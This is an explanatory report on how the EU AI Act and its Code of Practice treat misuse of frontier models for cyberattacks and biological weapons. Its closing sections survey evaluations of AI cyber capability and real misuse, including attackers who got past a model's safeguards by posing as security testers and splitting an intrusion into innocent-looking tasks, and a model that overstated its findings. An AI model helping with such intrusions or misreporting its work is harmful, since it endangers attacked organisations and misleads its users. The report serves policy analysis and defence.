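# Assessing and mitigating AI misuse risk across the European Union: cyberattacks and biological weapons

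## What does EU law require, and of whom?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of the Act regulates AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, according to their purpose. Chapter V covers the large models that many such systems run on, which have no single purpose. A model that drafts letters and repairs software may also be able to help someone break into a hospital's network or work towards a biological weapon. Chapter V therefore places duties on the company that develops the model, however customers later use it.

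For the most capable models, one of those duties is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". A systemic risk is, roughly, one that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause significant harm that spreads at scale. The full definition contains several tests, and it is harder to determine whether a given misuse meets them than which companies the duty binds.

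### Which models and which companies

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, cites a rule of thumb from the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. A model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, instead gives the threshold as more than 10²³ floating-point operations of training, where each operation is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Both thresholds cover many models, but the duties on systemic risk apply to only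 a few of them.

The provider is the person, company or public body that develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market. A developer in California or Hangzhou has the same duties as one in Paris once it offers its model in the EU, whether for payment or for free. A company also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own product and offers that product. Purely internal uses that affect nobody's rights are exempt, but the European Commission notes that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model, training it further for their own purposes, may become the provider of a new model. The Commission called deciding when this happens "a difficult question", and it expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to such modifiers only in clearly specified cases.

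Under Article 51, the main test for whether a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk is its capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* summarises the test as whether the model has high-impact capabilities, judged using appropriate technical tools and methods. Recital 111, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve, and a model at the frontier in 2025 may no longer be there in 2027.

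Comparing abilities is slow and open to dispute, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission estimates in its questions and answers that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. According to CSET, models above the threshold by mid-2025 included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The amount of computing is only a stand-in for ability, but it is a practical one because a developer has to reserve chips before training begins, and so usually knows in advance that a model will cross the threshold.

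Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. To do so, it must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk despite meeting the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

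The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. This matters for misuse because a cheaply trained model with the right tools could be as dangerous as an expensive one.

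The experts who drafted the EU's guidance for these providers doubted that the threshold would last. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that guidance, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Estimates at the time suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years, most of them presumably well behind the frontier. The experts urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and explore measures other than computing. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Until it does, the presumption will probably apply to more and more models that the definition was never meant to cover, and the procedure for contesting it will matter more.

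### The four duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic obligations under Article 53: to keep technical documentation, to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and to publish a summary of the training content. Article 55(1), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full, adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and the provider has to document it.
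- Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

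The cybersecurity duty covers attacks on the model, such as the theft of its parameters, while the risk that someone will use the model to attack others falls under the duties to assess and mitigate risk. Theft can also lead to misuse, because a thief who copies a model can run it without the provider's filters.

When the duties begin is more contested. The European Commission's reading is that a provider can have duties before a model reaches the market, although Article 2(8) might suggest otherwise because it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Article 55 expressly names risks that stem from development, and a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, possibly before training has finished. The AI Office therefore expects discussions with providers to start early in development.

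Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation rules, unless the model poses systemic risk. Once anyone can download a model's parameters, users can more easily remove or bypass its safeguards, so the Commission concludes that providers may need to assess and mitigate the risks before release.

Article 55 does not list required tests, set a level of acceptable risk or specify a format for reporting. A provider reading it alone would have trouble knowing when it had done enough.

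### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Article 56 provides for, contains the missing detail. Independent experts wrote it in a process that involved nearly a thousand stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, the Safety and Security Chapter (hereafter "the Code"), explains how the few providers whose models pose systemic risk can comply with Article 55.

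The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the whole code as a voluntary tool. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. However, its opening objectives, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore still find a breach of the Act by a signatory that followed every measure.

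Article 55(2) gives a "presumption of conformity" only to providers that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. CSET was mistaken when it wrote in 2025 that signing a code of practice brings this presumption. A provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

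Signing the Code still has advantages. In the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so they know fairly precisely what it will examine. The Commission may also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. These advantages led to an argument over how voluntary the Code is. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation seems overstated, since Meta refused and can still use the alternative route. But a company on that route has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough, and the Code is the obvious benchmark.

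As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and is still not on the list. The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are not on it either. This does not necessarily mean that they refused, but like Meta, they are bound in full by Article 55 if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The list also includes many small European firms that probably have no such model, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how much of frontier AI development the Code covers.

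Signatories make ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces and which come down to the following.

| No. | Subject | What the signatory commits to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Write, apply and update a general plan for managing systemic risk |
| 2 | Risk identification | Identify the model's systemic risks and develop risk scenarios for each |
| 3 | Risk analysis | Gather evidence, test the model, estimate each risk and monitor it after release |
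| 4 | Risk acceptance | Set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them and decide whether to proceed |
| 5 | Safety mitigations | Maintain safeguards throughout the model's life |
| 6 | Security mitigations | Guard against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release |
| 7 | Model Reports | Report on the model and its risks to the AI Office before release, and keep the report current |
| 8 | Responsibility | Assign roles for managing risk, fund them and promote a healthy risk culture |
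| 9 | Serious incidents | Track, document and report serious incidents |
| 10 | Documentation | Keep records and publish summaries where necessary |

The security commitment in the GPAI Code of Practice does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. Each new open-weight release can therefore shrink the set of models that signatories have promised to guard, although the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the AI Act has no such exemption. The commitment on responsibility is vaguer, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) aims to clarify it. Providers have to allocate four kinds of work: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements function.

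Commitments 2 to 6 form a cycle. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards or security measures and returns to identification, because the changed model may pose different risks. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice attack a power company, the provider might restrict who can use the relevant abilities, but it would then have to reassess the restricted model before releasing it. Signatories complete the whole cycle at least once before placing a model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they repeat it when their reasons for judging the risk acceptable no longer hold, or when use of the model changes substantially. Between full rounds they run lighter tests at points fixed in advance, such as after a certain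 amount of further training.

A signatory must confirm its Framework, the general plan, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the Framework. The notification is due within two weeks of the provider learning that a model will cross the threshold, so the AI Office should be able to read the Framework about seven weeks after the provider learns this.

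### The timetable, and what changed in 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and any model that reaches the market after that date must comply from the start. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls took effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

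The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law set out in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect six days before enforcement began. It drew attention mainly for delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* confirms that the obligations on general-purpose models and the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers kept their original dates. The operative text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, including the compute threshold and the four duties.

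It did make one small change to the standing of codes of practice, which Cooley's summary omits. The old Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by an implementing act, giving it "general validity" throughout the Union. CSET had expected the Commission to do this with the current Code. The new paragraph removes that option. The Commission, taking the AI Board's opinion into account, now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, publishes its assessment, and regularly checks whether the code is achieving its aims. Little changes for signatories, since the Commission had already found the Code adequate.

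The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's remit over products. The Commission already had exclusive authority over general-purpose models. The AI Office now supervises AI systems built on these models when the same corporate group provides both, with some exceptions, such as systems for law enforcement. When a company sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, one authority will usually be responsible for both.

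## When is misuse a systemic risk at Union level?

Many harmful uses of a powerful model fall outside the duty in Article 55, which covers only systemic risks. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines these in one long sentence. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, a risk is systemic if it

- is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models";
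- has "a significant impact on the Union market", either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; and
- "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider through the companies that build on its model to their customers.

### Harm, market and value chain

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An unlikely harm can therefore count if it would be severe enough, which matters a great deal for biological weapons. Foreseeable harm also counts, so a provider must start assessing the risk before the first attack.

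A risk can meet the clause on impact through the model's reach or through the harm itself. Reach matters most for flaws such as bias. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in the repository of the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes these as risks that become relevant when many people use a model. Serious misuse usually meets the clause through the harm. One attacker with one account may be enough to cause it, so a model with few users can still pose a systemic risk.

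What counts as an impact on the "Union market" is less clear. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe a narrow reading, under which only economic effects matter, and a broad one, under which the market includes the rights and rules that EU law builds into it. They prefer the broad reading. The choice hardly matters for cyberattacks and epidemics, since both would do a lot of economic damage, but it matters more for harms such as discrimination, whose effect on the market is diffuse.

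The third clause fits misuse awkwardly, because malicious software can spread between computers, and a virus between people, without an AI value chain. But the dangerous ability does travel along the value chain, since every product that runs on the model may pass it on to its users. Under the Code's slightly different wording, the *impact* must be able to propagate. Large cyberattacks and epidemics should meet the test under either wording.

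The European Commission's *Recital 110* makes it fairly clear that systemic risk includes deliberate misuse. Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. This one refers to "potential intentional misuse" and to the ways in which models can lower barriers to entry for weapons development. It also covers interference with critical infrastructure and offensive cyber capabilities, from discovering vulnerabilities to using them in an operation. It adds that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and depend on factors such as its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

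### What "specific to" means

The first clause causes most of the difficulty. Hardly any type of misuse is unique to the newest models, so whether misuse counts as a systemic risk depends on what has to be specific to those models. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of the clause.

On the first reading, the whole *category* of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. This reading is very unlikely to be right, because it would exclude cyberattacks, which older models can also assist with, even though recital 110 lists them.

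On the second, the *level* of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. A risk counts if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher with these models than with less advanced ones. For example, an old model may pose some biological risk, but a new one may give an attacker far more help.

On the third, the risk need only stem from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if older models share them. The ability to produce text would be enough, so large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact) would qualify.

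Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition, but they conclude that the second reading prevails. That reading fits the Act's graded definition of risk and the recital's statement that systemic risks grow with capabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also support this reading, since they let a provider contest its model's status by arguing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means. But the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own interpretation.

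On the second reading, a risk that frontier models and older models pose to roughly the same degree is not systemic, however high it is. Suppose a new model gives attackers a large advantage in January, and by December several cheaper models offer the same help. The danger to the public has grown, but less of it is specific to frontier models. Hacker and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its systemic-risk status because better models have appeared, although its own risks have not changed.

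They also disagree with the Commission about safeguards. They argue that a model should be classified as having systemic risk only if it actually poses one, and that a model with near-perfect guardrails might not. Under the Commission's guidelines, safeguards do not exempt a model from classification. A provider can rely on them to show that it has mitigated the risk, but it must keep assessing that risk. For misuse, the Commission's position is stronger because safeguards can fail.

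### Three cases

The Code's Appendix 1.2, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, turns the three clauses of the definition into three "essential characteristics" of systemic risk. It adds six "contributing characteristics", which inform the judgement of whether a risk is systemic. The Code sets no minimum number of these and gives them no weights.

Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. They do real damage, and criminals can send millions of them. But if a model from several years ago writes them just as well, the newest one adds little, and the risk fails the test of specificity. The risk could pass that test if a frontier model could run the whole campaign, researching thousands of targets and corresponding convincingly with each. The provider therefore has to ask what its model adds to phishing.

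Suppose that a model can find an unknown flaw in software used by hospitals in many member states and carry out most of an attack that exploits it. If older models cannot do this reliably, the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Delayed treatment harms public health, and the disruption affects suppliers and insurers as well as patients. The attack can also spread at scale, since every hospital with the same software has the same flaw and repeating the attack takes almost no extra effort. This case passes all three tests for systemic risk. It would be weaker if the flaw were already public and criminals had a ready-made tool for exploiting it, because the model would then contribute much less.

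**Help that brings a dangerous pathogen within reach of more people** also passes, provided that it goes well beyond what older models and other sources offer. A model that repeats a textbook would fail on specificity. But if a model guides a person through work that previously took years of training, it would probably pass, even if few people would ever attempt the work, because an epidemic could be so severe. The disease could spread through the Union wherever it was released. A poison that does not spread from person to person is a harder case under the third test, but signatories do not have to resolve it because the Code always requires them to assess chemical and biological attacks.

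The six contributing characteristics separate the cases further. The entries below are one plausible application of them.

| Contributing characteristic | Phishing text | Attack on hospital software | Help with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk grows with capability | Barely, once the text is fluent | Strongly | Strongly |
| Risk grows with reach | Yes | Partly, since one capable user may suffice | Partly, since more users means more chance of a malicious one |
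| Harm arrives quickly | Yes | Yes, perhaps before a repair exists | Slow to prepare, fast once a disease spreads |
| Harm cascades | Seldom | Yes, to emergency care and nearby hospitals | Yes, to health care, travel and trade |
| Harm is hard to reverse | Usually not | Systems recover, patients may not | Yes |
| A few actors can do disproportionate harm | To a limited extent | Yes | Yes |

Signatories of the Code must always assess four "specified" risks, including cyber offence and CBRN attacks, even if they expect their model to fail one of the three tests. For other risks, they compile a list of candidates, examine their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. The Code also requires signatories to interpret its appendix in good faith in light of the Act's definitions, which matters in doubtful cases. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, has to work directly from Article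 3(65) and the recital, but if it leaves out a risk on the Code's list, the Commission is likely to ask why.

Misuse that does not meet the tests for systemic risk, such as ordinary phishing, remains a matter for criminal law and other EU rules, which is one reason to expect gaps. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* tested the AI Act's provisions against malicious use in general and found their coverage uneven.

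### What "at Union level" adds

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", a phrase the Act does not define. Article 3(61) sets a minimum number of member states for a "widespread infringement". In one variant, the unlawful act must harm people in at least two member states besides the one where it took place, and in another the minimum is three member states. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) sets no such minimum, so a provider cannot dismiss a risk merely because the attack would strike a single country.

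The most obvious meaning is harm that crosses borders, as the hospital attack and the epidemic both would.

A second possibility is harm in one member state that affects the whole market. If a cyberattack closed the port of Rotterdam for a month, the physical disruption would be in the Netherlands, but factories in Germany and Austria would run short of parts. The words "impact on the Union market" support this reading, as does recital 110, which mentions a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city". An attack that poisoned one town's water supply would be a borderline case. It might not qualify on the narrow, economic reading of the market, but the harm to public health could be enough on the broad reading.

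"Systemic risk" might also refer to the combined effect of many models. This is closest to its original meaning in finance. Hacker and colleagues quote Kaufman and Scott's standard definition, the risk of breakdowns in an entire system rather than in its parts. For example, one bank's losses may look manageable until every bank is found to hold the same bad loans. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk in finance arises from connections inside the financial system, whereas the AI Act also covers risks from a model's interaction with the society around it. With misuse, the shock comes from an attacker outside the system, and the connections within the system determine how far the damage spreads.

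The first two meanings are compatible, and a careful provider would cover both. The third has some support in Article 55(1)(b), which, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, concerns risks that may stem from the use of general-purpose AI "models", in the plural. Under the Code, however, each signatory is to identify the risks "stemming from the model".

### Attackers can use more than one model

Assessing models one at a time can miss risk because attackers can use several. Someone planning a cyberattack could use one company's model for research and another's for programming, then turn to a downloaded model without safeguards for whatever the first two refuse to do. Each provider might test its own model, find that it cannot carry out the attack, and correctly report a low risk, even though the combination could be dangerous.

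The opposite problem arises when several models can each provide all the help an attacker needs. Suppose three models would each give a novice the same decisive help with a pathogen. If one disappeared, the novice would use another, so each provider could correctly argue that its own model makes no difference, even though the three models together would have made the attack possible. The specificity test makes this problem worse because it has each provider subtract what attackers can already do with other models, whereas an assessment of risk to the whole Union would have to consider the models' combined effect.

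The Code partly addresses the risk from several models together. Signatories must gather information that is not specific to their own model, and the suggested methods include market analyses of what other models can do. The Code also lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk, along with the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. A signatory that ignored the obvious combinations would therefore be assessing risk poorly. But a signatory can rarely test a competitor's unreleased model, and the Code does not make anyone responsible for estimating the joint risk.

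The AI Office receives reports from all the signatories and could in principle combine them. Uuk reported that the Office presented a review of AI capabilities and incidents to the Act's advisory forum in November 2026. The providers' own findings are harder to combine. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Two companies that both report "low" risk may therefore mean different things.

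### The dispute over breadth

The four specified risks are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Critics say this list reflects the priorities of the AI-safety community, which worries most about catastrophes, and question why it omits fundamental rights, which Article 3(65) names explicitly.

The argument became heated in March 2025, when the third draft of the Code moved risks to fundamental rights into a category that providers had to consider only in some circumstances. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* noted that the category's label had changed from "additional" to "optional". According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters reasoned that a model's developer cannot know every way others will use it, and that the companies building those applications should answer for human rights violations. The draft also referred to other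 laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the civil-society group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argued that the drafters had misread the Act by adding a second condition for systemic risk. A model first has to count as one of the most advanced, and then each risk has to result from its advanced capabilities. CDT thought the first condition should be enough, since a model that hundreds of products run on can amplify existing harms because it is so widely used. It also argued that other laws leave gaps, because most of them apply to finished AI systems or large platforms and seldom to the underlying models.

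The first objection is hard to reconcile with the Act, because the words "specific to" qualify the risk and not just the model. The independent experts who chaired the drafting read the definition the same way. In their statement on the final Code, they called the link to frontier capabilities the core of the definition and asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. CDT made a better argument, which accepts this reading. It cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds, some discrimination grows with capability and so could pass the specificity test.

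The final Code is a compromise. Its Appendix 1.1 requires signatories to consider every kind of harm named in Article 3(65), including harm to fundamental rights. When they list possible systemic risks, they must draw on examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and sexual images made without consent. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said in the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that the Code retained "important provisions on fundamental rights".

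Defenders can therefore say that the four specified risks are a minimum. Hacker and colleagues doubt that the wider duty will have much effect, and sexual deepfakes are an example of the problem. This form of misuse has already harmed many people and is on the Code's list of examples, so a signatory whose model makes images should consider it. But the signatory then has to decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Image models far from the frontier have produced such pictures for years, so the signatory could reasonably conclude that it is not and assess the risk no further.

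The signatory also makes this decision itself, at least initially. Carey argues that the Act leaves the category of systemic risk open-ended and lets private companies decide much of what it covers. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies measure a risk using a method that makes it look small. They were writing about AI systems, but companies have the same incentive when assessing models. The incentive is weaker for cyberattacks and biological weapons because signatories cannot leave them off their list of systemic risks, though they can still influence how large those risks appear.

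The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, shows that a broader approach was available. It applies its systemic-risk duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Instead of defining systemic risk, it lists four categories:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
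- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and minors.

Under the Digital Services Act, a systemic risk need not be specific to the most advanced platforms or affect the Union market. Fraudulent advertisements on a large social network could therefore count as a systemic risk even if a very old model wrote them.

Hacker and colleagues think that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. That seems right for discrimination and deepfakes, but the Digital Services Act's duties concern harm that spreads among a platform's users. A model can help one person build a weapon in a private conversation without spreading anything on a platform. Both laws apply when a large platform builds a general-purpose model into its service. Recital 118 of the AI Act then presumes that the platform's work under the Digital Services Act also satisfies the AI Act, unless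 significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Help with sophisticated cyberattacks or biological weapons would often be such a risk, so a platform that runs a frontier model should not expect its existing assessments to be enough.

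## How could AI models enable large-scale cyberattacks?

In a cyberattack, someone enters or disrupts computers without permission, usually to steal data, spy, extort money or stop a service from working. Most attacks are too small or simple to concern Article 55. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines the specified risk of cyber offence as risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure.

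A model can add to this risk through either of two effects. It may significantly lower the barriers for attackers, so that people without the skills or money for such an attack can now attempt one. Or it may significantly increase the damage that capable attackers, such as intelligence services, can do. The definition gives four examples of how this could happen:

- automated vulnerability discovery, which means finding mistakes in software that would let an outsider in;
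- exploit generation, which means writing a program that takes advantage of such a mistake;
- operational use, which means carrying out the intrusion, from the first look at the target to the theft of data;
- attack scaling, which means doing this to many victims at once.

A large-scale cyberattack can involve finding a vulnerability in widely used software, writing code to exploit it, moving through the victim's network, and repeating the attack on other targets. An AI model that helps with only one of these steps can still enable an attack.

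There are different kinds of evidence on each route. Test scores show what a model can do in a simulation, often with its safeguards switched off. Records of criminal and state use show what attackers have done with models, but they come mainly from AI companies, each of which sees only its own customers. Measurements of what victims lost are much scarcer, partly because nobody can be sure what the attackers would have managed without AI.

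### Finding flaws and writing exploits

A flaw that a software maker does not know about is valuable to an attacker because no fix exists yet. Finding such a flaw has usually taken a specialist, and turning it into a working exploit often takes a different skill.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests both skills together in a set of small, self-contained tasks, and rates each task by how long it would take a human expert. In its setup, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, tracks growth in the length of tasks that models can complete at this success rate. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview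 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more.

The exact doubling time is uncertain. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest, and the test included only six long tasks. The institute also limited how much text the models could process per task, which made them look weaker than they were. Without the limit, they succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a time. By the spring of 2026, the best models were therefore too capable for this test to measure, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones.

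Attackers have also used models to look for flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates set up Claude, Anthropic's model, to search security and network products around the clock. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month that were previously unknown. Some may have been false alarms, but the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product through its own laboratory tests. It also had working exploits for several families of network devices. The group then tried to use exploits against devices belonging to government organisations in several countries.

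Another case is closer to what the Code means by lower barriers. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, using Claude to write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in widely used website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic sees this as evidence that AI turns low-level activists into serious threats. That may be right, but it is hard to judge from one case without knowing how skilled the activist already was.

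Most misuse is less ambitious. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders used Claude to develop malicious software, which they could have prepared long before connecting to a victim's network.

### Carrying out the attack

An attacker who gets into one computer still has to find out what else is on the network, gain access to more important machines and reach the valuable data without attracting attention. This takes planning over many steps, and until recently AI models tended to lose track of the plan partway through.

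The AI Security Institute measures this ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, tests a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Such systems run physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations.

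In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. The institute reported that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview did considerably better a few weeks later.

| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
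| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (better-protected company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is the AI Security Institute's hardest range. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its designers did not plant a way in. The Astra models found routes that the designers had not intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

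These results do not show that a customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a real company with the same success. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, is probably more informative than Astra's perfect score. OpenAI's own assessment is consistent with that contrast. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that, by the company's account, Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI would at first offer the strongest cyber abilities only to trusted testers.

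The best-known case of AI use in a real cyberattack predates all of these tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

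The group's operators posed as employees of a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Their software divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and passed these to copies of Claude. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

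That percentage measures effort and is a poor guide to how well the attack went. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the roughly 30 targets seem to have escaped. The group relied overwhelmingly on security tools that anyone can obtain, so its innovation was in how it organised the work. A state-sponsored group presumably had skilled people already, and the model mainly let them do more.

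It is less clear how common such operations are. In the study by Guru and colleagues, only 54 of the 832 account holders (6.5%) used AI to move through a victim's network. But the share that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of that increase, and the researchers included only accounts they had enough detail on. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that the method of the 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from intelligence services to individuals. However, the company chose those cases because they were notable, so they reflect what more advanced attackers do rather than what is typical.

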